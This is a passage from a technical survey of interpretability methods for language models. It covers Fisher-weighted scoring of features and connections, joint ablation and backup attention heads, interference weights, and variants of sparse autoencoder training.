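Single-component measures did poorly here too. For changes between checkpoints, the sum of the eight heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with the summed KL divergence of the single removals, but only 0.03 (interval −0.15 to 0.20) with the effect of the joint removal. These two correlations aren't quite comparable, because the joint effect was measured as the fall in the logit difference, not as a KL divergence. The trace sum's correlation with the summed falls in logit difference from single removals was only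 0.22, so some of the drop from 0.71 to 0.03 comes from the change of measure. Because a sum of traces has no cross terms between heads, this result is evidence against adding up single scores. The evidence against pair terms comes from the logit differences.

The method of removal matters even more for groups than for single components. In a separate batch of bracket strings, setting the eight heads' outputs to zero lowered the logit difference by 1.78, but replacing them with their average at each position lowered it by 0.14. Most of the heads' joint contribution was therefore an average output that did not depend on the particular string. On natural text containing brackets, zeroing lowered the logit difference by 2.28 and averaging lowered it by 1.69.

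### Finding backups by removing the main component first

Transformers often compensate for damage, a behaviour that researchers call self-repair. The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, produce most of this answer. Removing all three reduces the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads increase their contribution.

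In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for such backups. They prove that, in the intact model, a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, derivatives and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. Pair terms don't distinguish the two either, because a component whose derivative is zero has a pair term of zero with every other component. To find the backup, one has to remove the main component and then measure the others again.

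Their method takes a set of main components S and a list of candidates:

1. Remove each candidate from the intact model and record the change in the logits.
2. Remove S, and take the resulting logits as a new starting point.
3. Remove each candidate as well, and record the further change.
4. Measure both changes as δᵀFδ, averaged over inputs, and rank the candidates by how much the second exceeds the first.

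Both measurements use the F computed from the intact model's prediction, so a difference between them can't come from a change of metric. The logit changes are measured directly, not estimated with a linear approximation of the network. For a large change, δᵀFδ no longer approximates twice the KL divergence, but the method only requires a consistent measure of size.

The further change in step 3 includes the candidate's pairwise interactions with each member of S, its three-way interactions with each pair of members, and so on up to the whole set. Gong and colleagues show that the difference between the two logit changes is exactly the sum of these interactions, so there is no need to measure each one separately. Scoring the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took six minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts.

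On the name-mover task, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 percent of the time. The figure was 66.5 percent for the best method that used only the intact model, and 75.8 percent for ranking heads by their effect after removing S, without subtracting their effect before. Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the output. With those sets the method's figure fell to about 40 percent, so the ranking depended on which heads were removed and not just on damage in general. The list still contained many false positives. With 8 backups among 141 candidates, its average precision was 0.56, compared with about 0.06 for a random order.

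The Fisher weighting contributed little to this gain. With ordinary squared length instead, the ranking figure was still 90.5 percent. A gradient-based approximation, computed once with S present and once without, reached 93.8 percent. So almost all of the gain came from comparing the two states, and derivatives worked nearly as well as finite removals when computed both with and without S.

To check that the chosen heads were responsible for the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and fixed the outputs of the top eight heads at their values in the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The evidence is weaker outside this task. Over twelve tests on four types of head, the method's scores had an average correlation of 0.12 with measured repair, though the correlation was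 positive in eleven of the tests.

### How nearly features from sparse autoencoders add up

Features from sparse autoencoders may behave more simply than attention heads, which are large components. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this by removing random subsets of features. For each prompt, they took the 16 features with the largest activations at one layer and token position, and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error. They ran the model with 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets and recorded one measure of its behavior on the task for each run. They then fitted an additive model to 256 of these runs and tested it on the other 128.

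The additive model's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the measured behaviour across 18 combinations of three language models and six tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and recalling facts. Adding a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in every combination. Adding the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms helped less.

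How close the effects were to additive depended partly on the choice of features. Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions into 16 others that spanned the same space and had the same sum. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the additive model left 2 percent of the variation unexplained with the original features and 12 percent with the rotated ones. It fit the original features better in all 18 combinations. This is encouraging for scoring features one at a time, because the effects of the autoencoder's directions combine more simply than those of arbitrary directions.

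Ma and colleagues don't use the Fisher metric. They prove that the additive model is exact if the behaviour is a linear function of the activation, up to a constant, so their pair coefficients are nonzero only where the response to one feature depends on another. The pair term leaves out this dependence, and under the KL divergence even perfectly additive features would have pair terms.

The effects of features add up well even though heads compensate strongly for one another, perhaps partly because of where the backups are. If a later layer compensates for a missing feature, it does so every time that feature is missing, so the compensation appears in this test only as a smaller single effect. A backup shows up as an interaction only if it is one of the 16 features. A few strongly interacting pairs could also go unnoticed among the 120 pairs, because the averages reflect the total variation.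 Features are also smaller than heads, and when Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the effects became more additive in eight of nine settings.

The results differ when features are added from outside. In a test with 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B, the additive model's rank correlation with the measured effect on a set of exam questions was 0.59. Including pair coefficients raised it to 0.78 but still left 39 percent of the variation unexplained.

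### Integrated Hessians

A different way to allow for large changes is to follow the features as they fade in. Joseph Janizek and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, Integrated Hessians, in 2021, and Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, derive it by applying the Integrated Gradients method twice. One chooses an output f, such as a log probability, and a baseline, such as all feature activations at zero. The score of features i and j is then

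a_i a_j ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂a_i∂a_j ds dt

with the second derivative taken where every activation is st times its actual value. The scores for all pairs, together with a term for each feature on its own, add up exactly to the difference in f between the actual input and the baseline. If f is additive, every pair score is zero.

Integrated Hessians can therefore detect a backup that begins to act only when the main feature is at half strength, which no derivative at the intact model would reveal. But its scores don't equal the interaction that joint ablation measures. For f = a_i a_j, joint ablation gives an interaction of a_i a_j, while Integrated Hessians assigns a quarter of this to each of the pairs (i, j) and (j, i), and the remaining half to the features' own terms. It also follows a single path, on which all the features shrink together, so it misses interactions that occur only when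 one feature is absent and the other is at full strength. Butler and colleagues recovered the known interactions of a synthetic function with eight inputs, but did not test language models.

### Choosing between the pair term and joint ablation

Pair terms take almost no computation once one has the single scores. With 70 active features, the logit effects behind those scores also give all 2,415 pair terms, whereas ablation would need a further run for each pair. A sensible procedure is to compute all the pair terms and use ablation on the cases where they are likely to fail:

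1. Compute the pair terms and pick out the pairs with the largest ones, positive or negative. Add any pair that a conclusion depends on, even if its pair term is small.
2. For each of these pairs, remove the first feature, the second, and both, and record the full logits each time.
3. Subtract the two single logit changes from the joint one, and measure what is left with F. If it is small compared with the single changes, the features have additive effects on the logits, and only their overlap matters.
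4. To look for backups, remove one important feature, recompute G, and see which other features' scores have risen. This takes one new set of passes for the whole dictionary. In the network where either feature is enough, the second feature's predicted effect would rise from 0 to 0.45 nats as soon as the first was gone.

The pair term can be inaccurate even when the features' effects on the logits add, because the softmax is nonlinear too. If the two "cup" features were ten times stronger, the pair term would be 0.46 nats, but the true excess over the separate effects would be 0.20. Adding up the logit changes and putting the total into the exact formula for the divergence corrects this error without another run of the model.

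Because a cosine can't exceed 1, the formula predicts that the effect of removing two features together is at most twice the sum of their separate effects. For n features, the limit is n times the sum. If the measured joint effect is well above this limit, the quadratic formula has failed, most likely because of a backup.

The pair term should be enough to describe which active features work together or against each other in a particular prediction, as long as the features are weak and the measured effects of removing each one alone agree with their scores. It is safest in late layers, where less computation remains. Ma and colleagues found that effects were closer to additive in late layers than in early ones in eight of nine comparisons. Joint ablation is necessary before calling a group of features dispensable or redundant, and before removing many low-scoring features at once, because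 a good backup feature would also have a low score.

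## Weighting the connections between features in different layers

To explain how a model makes a prediction, we also need to know which earlier features determine the activations of later ones. A model has far more connections than features, and a connection's size, like an activation's, is a poor measure of its importance.

### Virtual weights and interference

A feature i in an early layer adds a_i d_i to the residual stream, where a_i is its activation and d_i is the direction it writes. A feature j in a later layer has a reading vector r_j, and its activation depends on the dot product of r_j with the residual stream. The virtual weight from the source i to the target j is w = r_jᵀd_i. Through this direct path, the source changes the target's input by w·a_i, and w is the same in every text. The virtual weight leaves out layer normalization and any influence that passes through attention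 heads or other layers in between.

Because of superposition, nearly every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight. There are 268 million pairs between two layers of 16,384 features each. If the directions were random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the typical overlap would be about 0.02 and the largest about 0.12. Training can't set all these weights independently, because the two sets of directions contain only about 75 million numbers.

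For example, suppose a later layer copies each of the three features at 120 degrees in a plane by reading along its direction. The virtual weight from each feature to its own copy is 1, and to each of the other two copies it is −1/2. Copying requires only the weights of 1. The weights of −1/2 do no harm when only one feature is active, but when two are active with strength 1, each reduces the other's copy to 1/2.

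Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study this effect in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using small networks that pass many features through a few dimensions. They call the unwanted connections interference weights and consider two definitions. Under the first, interference is the difference between the observed weights and those the model would ideally have. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it.

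In one of their experiments, they trained a network to reproduce a sparse set of connections they had chosen among 128 features, using only 16 dimensions. They could then compare the trained weights with the intended ones. The real and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Shi and colleagues note the same overlap for one feature of a trained language model.

Olah and colleagues present their note as preliminary, but others have since used its toy model as a test case. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learned a ranking of the 128 × 128 virtual weights and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. The pruned network had a lower loss than the original, so the original's interference weights were together making its predictions worse.

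An overlap between directions can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that if two features tend to occur together, a model can arrange their directions so that their contributions reinforce each other. Whether a connection is interference therefore depends on its effect on real text, which the directions alone don't determine.

### From a weight to a change in the prediction

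The metric can estimate that effect. Suppose the source and target are both active and we cut the connection between them. The target's activation falls by w·a_i, so the vector it adds to the residual stream changes by −w·a_i d_j. The quadratic formula then gives

KL(p, p') ≈ ½ (w·a_i)² d_jᵀGd_j

with G taken at the point where the target adds its output. The table compares two connections from a source with activation 1. The first target raises a token that has a probability of one in ten thousand. The second is the feature from the three-token example that raises "cup" and lowers "glass".

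| Target | Virtual weight | Squared Fisher norm d_jᵀGd_j | Predicted KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 2.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.00011 |
| "cup" over "glass" | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.0178 | 0.0179 |

The second weight is a tenth the size of the first, but the formula gives it 89 times the effect.

The formula assumes a small change, and the change in the first row is large enough to make the prediction nearly twice the exact value. If the weight were −2.0, cutting the connection would raise the rare token's probability instead, and the exact divergence would be 0.00044 nats, about twice the prediction. Neither error changes which of the two connections ranks higher.

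It also assumes that the target responds linearly. Feature activations can't fall below zero, so if the target's activation is 0.5 and the connection supplies 2.0, cutting the connection can lower the activation by only 0.5. Inhibition is a more serious problem, because a negative-weight connection may be keeping the target off. The target's derivative is then zero, so a linear estimate assigns the connection no effect, even though cutting it could turn the target on.

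The formula gives the effect of cutting one connection at a time. Cutting both of two connections that each supply 0.2 to the "cup" feature would have an effect of 0.071 nats, twice the sum of their separate effects, for the same reason that pairs of features in one layer have a pair term.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic applied a weighting of this kind to every connection in a small transformer. The model has one layer, about 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalization, so every direct path is a fixed product of matrices.

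They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider network trained to predict the layer's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. They then wrote out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, the 4,096 transcoder features and the logits, including those that pass through attention. This produced about 331 million weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters in the model. They kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction, so the expanded model gives the same predictions as the original.

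They gave each weight an effectiveness, defined as

½ E[aᵀFa]

where a is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits and E is the average over about 537 million tokens of training text. F is the softmax Fisher matrix, computed from the model's own predictions. Effectiveness is therefore a true Fisher quantity, not an empirical one, and estimates the average KL divergence in nats from removing the weight. Since F is also the Gauss-Newton curvature of the cross-entropy in the logits, one could equally call it a Gauss-Newton quantity.

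How closely it matches the formula for cutting a connection depends on the target:

- For a weight onto the logit of token k, the contribution is w·s, where s is the source's activation, and the effectiveness is ½w² E[s² p_k(1 − p_k)]. The logit is linear in the weight, so the only approximation is the quadratic one for the softmax.
- For a weight onto a transcoder feature, the effectiveness is ½ E[(Δa_j)² d_jᵀGd_j]. Here Δa_j is the actual change in the target's activation, found by subtracting w·s from its input and applying its threshold again. If the target stays active, this is the formula above, averaged over text. It also captures connections that hold a target off, which a purely local metric would miss.
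- For the weights that determine where attention heads look, Turner and colleagues derive the shift in attention exactly for a single use of the weight. They then hold the set of active features fixed and drop the covariances between different features and between the direct and indirect routes to the logits. These scores are a rougher approximation.

They also tried ignoring the covariances between tokens, which gave scores that agreed less well with the effect on the loss. In the three-token example, ignoring them would reduce the "cup" feature's squared norm from 0.89 to 0.49. A feature that raises all three logits equally would have a squared norm of 0.58 instead of zero.

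The second measure, helpfulness, is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. It is positive if the weight improves the predictions and negative if it makes them worse. For a weight onto the logit of token k, the exact change in the loss is the KL divergence plus a first-order term, so

helpfulness ≈ effectiveness + w·E[s(y_k − p_k)]

where y_k is 1 if token k came next and 0 otherwise. For a positive weight, the last term is negative if the model already predicts the token too often where the source is active.

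Suppose a source token raises the logit of "jug" by 1, and the resulting probabilities are 0.1 for "jug" and 0.5 and 0.4 for the other two tokens. The effectiveness of this weight is 0.045 nats, whatever the next token is. Removing the weight raises the average loss by 0.235 nats if "jug" follows in 30 percent of such cases, but lowers it by 0.065 nats if "jug" never follows, so a connection can affect predictions strongly and still make them worse.

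Training can leave harmful weights in place because it can't adjust each virtual weight independently. All the virtual weights share 256 dimensions, so changing one changes many others. If training could set each weight onto a logit to its own best value, removing one would never lower the loss, because the loss is a convex function of any single such weight. Some of the harmful weights may instead result from short training, since the model's loss was still falling when Turner and colleagues stopped.

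### Which connections the tiny model uses

The clearest example of interference involves the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set, so any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other contributions keep "utions" improbable. Those most effective weights all go to plausible upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second.

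This case is particularly convincing because both ends of the connection are tokens, so errors in finding the features can't explain it.

The largest weights sometimes mark helpful connections. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights onto the byte tokens that begin Chinese characters, and these connections are among its most helpful. But a feature that responds mainly to word endings in French and other European languages has its largest weights onto Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves the connections to Arabic-script tokens down the list, but leaves some harmful connections mixed with the helpful ones near the top.

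Another feature, which fires on line breaks in repeated blocks of code declarations, shows why inhibition matters. Its largest positive inputs come from position in the text, but these are nearly irrelevant because an opposite input through attention cancels most of them. The most effective connections include negative ones from other whitespace tokens. These keep the feature from firing on those tokens, where attention supplies input similar to that at line breaks.

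To see whether these patterns hold more generally, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights over a billion tokens, sampling extra weights from the extremes of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. The middle range contained both helpful and harmful weights, but the most effective weights were all helpful. Within each kind of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. High effectiveness is therefore good evidence that a connection is useful in this model, although the formula doesn't guarantee it.

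They then removed weights in order of effectiveness and measured the loss on held-out text.

| Share of weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45 percent | 0.00015 |
| 70 percent | 0.011 |
| 85 percent | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level of pruning. This is strong evidence that a weight's size is a poor measure of its importance. It is weaker evidence for the Fisher weighting, because effectiveness also accounts for how often and how strongly the source is active, which size ignores. An earlier Anthropic measure, expected residual attribution, multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation while the target is active and doesn't use F. Turner and colleagues report that its scores are quite similar to effectiveness scores and caution against overstating the importance of switching to effectiveness. As with Xu's truncation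 experiment, most of the gain may come from including the activations.

The model was still too complicated to read after pruning. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had a positive average helpfulness. Most of these contributed very little, and an estimated 2.4 percent of all weights accounted for 90 percent of the total positive helpfulness. But that 2.4 percent is still about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only those connections also assumes that effects measured one weight at a time still hold when millions of weights are missing.

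Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would help much, because so many of the weights are useful. They suspect the problem is the choice of tokens and transcoder features as units, and that other units might have far fewer important connections between them. They also expect the calculation to scale poorly to frontier models for connections that don't end at the logits.

### The Local Interaction Basis

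An earlier project had tried to find such units directly. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, looked for directions in each layer that affect later layers and have few strong connections to one another. Their method works as follows:

1. In each layer, find the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, a step called principal component analysis (PCA). Drop those with almost no variance and rescale the others to a variance of 1.
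2. Starting near the output and working backwards, compute the Jacobian from each layer's rescaled activations to the features already chosen in the next layer.
3. Average JᵀJ over the data and take its eigenvectors as the new directions. Drop those with eigenvalues near zero, and multiply each remaining activation by the square root of its eigenvalue.
4. Measure the connections between the resulting features in neighbouring layers with integrated gradients, and remove the weakest to see how many the model needs.

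The third step drops directions that vary a great deal but have no effect on the next layer. Since the activations have a variance of 1 by then, each eigenvalue combines how much a direction varies with how strongly it affects the next layer. This resembles an averaged Fisher score, except that the matrix is JᵀJ, without the weighting by F, and the Jacobian extends only to the next layer, although the backward rescaling passes on some information about later ones.

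Bushnaq and colleagues also tried extending the Jacobian to the final layer. On a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, this left 131 necessary connections across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP layer, compared with 133 and 82 for the local version. They kept the local version because it took less computation.

The method worked fairly well on small networks. In five versions of the addition model, 14 of the 25 leading directions between the attention and MLP layers seemed to have no effect on later layers with PCA alone, compared with 3 with the new basis. The new basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five versions, but across the MLP in only three. Its features weren't consistently easier to interpret.

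The results were clearer for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The new basis needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer and every training run. In one run, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, although each hidden layer had 60 neurons. The method also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several. Setting the value along that direction to its average for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. This gain shows that the direction carries the distinction, but because the correction uses the true label, it doesn't show that the network had been misusing the direction.

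The method failed on language models. In the sixth block of GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning. With either the new basis or PCA, one could remove 80 to 95 percent of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1 nats, and the new basis was only slightly better. In Tinystories-1M, a model with one million parameters, the new basis consistently needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention and MLP layers. The remaining connections were still too dense, and the features were no easier to interpret.

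Bushnaq and colleagues suspect it was wrong to assume that language models have no more features than dimensions. If they are right, the failure is weak evidence about whether weighting connections by their effects is useful, because it would probably have occurred with F in the formula too.

Later work has mostly dropped that assumption. One approach, parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into many simple components, only a few of which matter on any given input. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether it separates intended connections from a known amount of interference. Olah and colleagues question its assumption that a network's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. In their example, two features share one dimension in opposite directions, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 is enough, but adding one such weight per feature would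 give 4.

### Making connections sparse during training

Another approach keeps large dictionaries and changes how they are trained. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output. In addition to the usual reconstruction errors, they penalize the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the Jacobian of the output features with respect to the input features. This encourages each output feature to depend on only a few input features. Because these connections pass through the MLP, they can change from one input to the next, unlike virtual weights.

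With 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobians for a batch of 1,000 tokens would have about a trillion entries. But only 32 features are active on each side at any token, so the method needs only 1,024 entries per token. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula that computes these entries with three matrix multiplications instead of repeated backward passes. Training the pair of autoencoders takes about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

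In Pythia-410m, a moderate penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries, while reconstruction quality fell only slightly and interpretability scores stayed similar. The Jacobians were also sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, and the penalty produced a larger improvement in the trained ones. This suggests that the method finds some structure the model has learned, since otherwise it should have worked as well on random weights.

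Farnik and colleagues also tested whether targets respond linearly. They lowered an active input feature by 1 (the median activation was 2.5) and compared the resulting change in an output feature with the change the Jacobian predicted. The two nearly matched for 97.7 percent of pairs. This result gives the connection formula some support, at least across a single MLP layer and for changes smaller than full removal. However, the penalty makes the responses more linear, so the match may be worse for dictionaries trained without it.

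The penalty doesn't depend on how the output features affect the prediction. With a source activation of 1, it would penalize the connection of 2.0 to the rare-token feature ten times as much as the connection of 0.2 to the "cup" feature, although cutting the second changes the prediction far more. Training could therefore weaken a connection that matters to remove a larger one that doesn't. Multiplying each entry by its target's Fisher norm, √(d_jᵀGd_j), would reverse the order, giving a penalty of 0.02 for the first connection and 0.19 for the second, but it would require estimating the metric during training.

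## Using the metric to find and group features

A Fisher score can rank only the features already in a dictionary, and ordinary training may have left out some that matter. A sparse autoencoder minimises the squared Euclidean length of its error e = h − ĥ, where h is an activation and ĥ its reconstruction. This error changes the prediction by about ½ eᵀGe nats, where G is the metric, so a reconstruction with a smaller squared error can change the prediction more than one with a larger error.

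Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and an autoencoder can use only one feature, along one axis or the other. A one-unit change in the first coordinate has a squared Fisher norm of 0.001. A one-unit change in the second changes the logits by (1, −1, 0) in the three-token example, so its squared Fisher norm is 0.89. The table shows both choices for the activation (3, 0.5).

| Coordinate kept | Error e | Squared Euclidean error | Squared Fisher error eᵀGe | Predicted KL |
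|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Second | (3, 0) | 9 | 0.009 | 0.0045 |

Minimising the Euclidean error keeps the first coordinate, even though dropping the second changes the prediction about 25 times as much as dropping the first. If most activations look like this one, a dictionary with only one direction will learn the first axis under the Euclidean objective and the second axis under the Fisher objective.

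Two reconstructions of an activation can have the same Euclidean error but preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constructs a two-dimensional example in which two reconstructions have the same squared error and one active feature per input, but each preserves some linear readout of the activation better than the other does. Reconstruction error and sparsity, the two figures that papers usually report for an autoencoder, therefore don't determine which information it preserves.

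*The Geometric Wall* calls the problem an objective-metric mismatch and writes out G, but does not compute it. Its experiments address a separate difficulty, that a dictionary of straight directions has to approximate activations on a curved surface. They relate the errors of 844 Gemma autoencoders to the dimension and curvature of the activations, both measured with Euclidean distances, so they don't show how much the choice of objective matters.

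In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence from GPT-2. They added random vectors to activations and found that a vector's length correlated only weakly with the resulting change in loss. A vector's effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction. The product of the vector and the loss gradient generally predicted the change better, especially in later layers and for small vectors.

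### Weighting the error or training on the output

The most direct remedy is to train on eᵀGe. This doesn't require forming G, because the log-probability gradient g of a token sampled from p gives the estimate (gᵀe)², just as it does for feature scores. The gradient depends on the original activation, not the autoencoder, so one can compute it once and store it with the activation. Training would then take little more computation than usual.

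This loss hardly penalises errors along directions where G is close to zero, so a reconstruction could drift far enough along them that the quadratic approximation no longer holds. Adding a small multiple of the Euclidean error to the loss would prevent this, but the result would again depend partly on the coordinates.

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no sparse autoencoder trained on a loss weighted by G. Some recent methods instead use a Fisher or Gauss-Newton matrix to improve how the autoencoder learns. Picozzi multiplies each update to the feature directions by the inverse of E[aaᵀ], where a is the list of feature activations. Over three paired runs, this raised explained variance from 0.535 to 0.622 and the share of features that ever fired from 22 to 62 percent. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026),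 a similar correction can compensate for the slow learning of rare features. Neither matrix includes information about the language model's predictions.

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) comes closer to testing the weighted loss. It compares autoencoders trained on the logits, after subtracting the average logit, with autoencoders trained on the hidden state that produces them. Squared error in the logits weights the hidden state's error by how strongly the final matrix amplifies each direction. If that matrix multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as an equal error in the second. Unlike the Fisher metric, this weighting gives plausible and implausible tokens equal weight.

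In synthetic data with 16 known features in eight dimensions, training recovered the features better in the space where they had equal lengths. When they had equal lengths before the amplification, training without it recovered them with an average cosine of 0.84, compared with 0.50 for training on the logits, which include it. When they had equal lengths in the logits, the averages were 0.48 without the amplification and 0.84 on the logits. Weighting by the output can therefore make the features that generated the data harder to recover.

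On three language models, the autoencoders trained without the amplification reconstructed the hidden state better in all 18 settings, while those trained on the logits reconstructed the logits better in 17. Each objective mostly improved the quantity it measured, and a loss weighted by G would probably do the same. That is useful for explaining predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model computes with the resulting features.

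The second remedy is to insert the reconstruction into the model and train on the KL divergence from the original prediction, as Braun and colleagues did. This objective is nearly the same as the first remedy's objective for small errors, but only the KL divergence remains exact for large ones. However, every training step then needs a forward and a backward pass through the later layers.

Training only on the output also allows reconstructions that produce the right prediction through unusual computations in the model. Olmo and colleagues mention a hypothesis that such autoencoders exploit regions of activation space that the model does not normally use. The weighted loss would allow similar reconstructions, because it also ignores errors that don't affect the output.

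### Selecting features by their gradients

Olmo and colleagues take a third approach, the gradient sparse autoencoder. An ordinary TopK autoencoder keeps the k features with the largest activations. Theirs ranks the features by

a_i (1 + β |gᵀd_i|)

where g is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the activation. The selected features keep their ordinary activations, and training still minimises the Euclidean error. The output affects the dictionary indirectly. Training updates only the selected features, so directions with little effect on the loss get fewer chances to improve the reconstruction.

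They set β to 100,000. The average slopes |gᵀd_i| they report are only about 0.00002 to 0.00003, so for a typical feature the gradient term is two or three times as large as the activation. They found that performance got worse if β was too large.

The square of a_i gᵀd_i is the feature's score under the empirical Fisher, so whether the autoencoder selects a feature depends on which token comes next in the text. Replacing |gᵀd_i| with √(d_iᵀGd_i) would remove this dependence.

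The main experiments used layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 15,360 features and about 14 million training tokens. At the same sparsity, the gradient autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones and raised the model's loss slightly less. With 32 active features, 34 percent of the gradient autoencoder's features were inactive for five batches in a row, compared with 43 percent for the ordinary autoencoder and 29 percent for one trained on the KL divergence.

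The difference was larger for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activation to change the output. For each feature, Olmo and colleagues picked the tokens that scored highest when its direction was multiplied by the unembedding. On average, steering with gradient-selected features raised the probability of these tokens over five times as much as steering with ordinary features, and raised that of other tokens less. The strongest features in the two dictionaries were similar, and most of the gain came from having fewer features that did not raise the probability of their tokens. Three human raters found the gradient-selected features about as interpretable as ordinary ones.

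The steering result is better evidence for the method than the small improvement in loss. The autoencoder uses the correct next token to select features, and the loss measures the probability of that same token, which may give the autoencoder an advantage. The training was also short, and differences between autoencoders can shrink with more data. In Xiao and Wilson's experiments, longer training cut one reconstruction gap from 0.0198 to 0.0016. *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis?* (mongoobi, 2026), a blog post, reports a small experiment in which explained variance and preserved loss ranked two Pythia autoencoders in opposite orders after 10 million tokens, but in the same order after 50 million.

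Later work tried to reduce the computation or avoid it. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, object that gradient-based training needs many backward passes and that inserting the reconstructions still raises the loss significantly. They keep the autoencoder fixed and fine-tune the language model instead, but the features then describe the adapted model, not the original. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) proposes replacing full training on the output with a short final stage of fine-tuning. Neither method requires G, but stored gradients could also reduce the computation by avoiding passes through the model while the autoencoder trains.

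### Factoring the Fisher matrices of many examples

One can also look for features without an autoencoder, by decomposing Fisher matrices themselves. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, use the Fisher matrix for the model's weights, computed separately for each example. If the model doesn't rely on some weights for an example, changing them slightly won't change its prediction, so the matrix shows which weights matter there. Their method, NPEFF, looks for patterns that recur across these matrices:

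1. For each example, take the gradient of every possible output's log probability with respect to the weights, and multiply it by the square root of that probability. The outer products of these vectors add up to the Fisher matrix. If there are too many outputs, use a few random mixtures of them instead.
2. Compress each gradient with a random projection that roughly preserves inner products, and scale all the matrices to the same size.
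3. Find shared vectors v_c and nonnegative coefficients w_nc such that Σ_c w_nc v_c v_cᵀ is as close as possible to the matrix of each example n. The algorithm updates only the vectors at first, and then the vectors and coefficients in turn.
4. Inspect the examples with the largest coefficients for each component. To test the component, reconstruct its direction in the uncompressed weights, assuming that few weights are involved, and change the model along it.

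In a later revision, Matena and Raffel applied the method to SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. For the topics of questions, human raters saw a common theme in the top examples of 78 percent of components, compared with 3 percent of random groups. For trivia questions, the figures were 90 percent and 1 percent. One component grouped questions about the year someone died.

Changing the weights along a component altered predictions on its top examples 12 to 45 times as much as on random examples, depending on the task. The method can't determine a component's sign, because v and −v give the same matrix, so Matena and Raffel tried both signs and reported the larger ratio, which somewhat favours the method. Even so, the top examples were not unusually sensitive to weight changes in general, so the components do seem to affect specific behaviour.

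To see what the full Fisher matrix adds, they also ran the factorization with only the gradient of the most likely output. They counted the components whose top 16 examples all had the same correct label but not the same prediction. Such a component reflects something relevant to the task that doesn't determine the answer on its own. With two possible labels, 15.0 percent of components fit this description using the full matrix, and 14.6 percent using the single gradient. With 151 labels, the figures were 20.5 and 1.8 percent.

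This is good evidence for including every plausible output when there are many. Drawing labels from the model instead of using random mixtures reduced the 20.5 percent to 11.3 percent, probably because a few draws often miss the unlikely labels. However, the single gradient was slightly better at producing selective weight changes on all four tasks, so the full matrix isn't better for every purpose.

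An ordinary sparse autoencoder reached 6.3 percent on the task with 151 labels. The comparison is weak because that autoencoder was trained on only one activation from each of the 23,700 task examples, far less data than usual.

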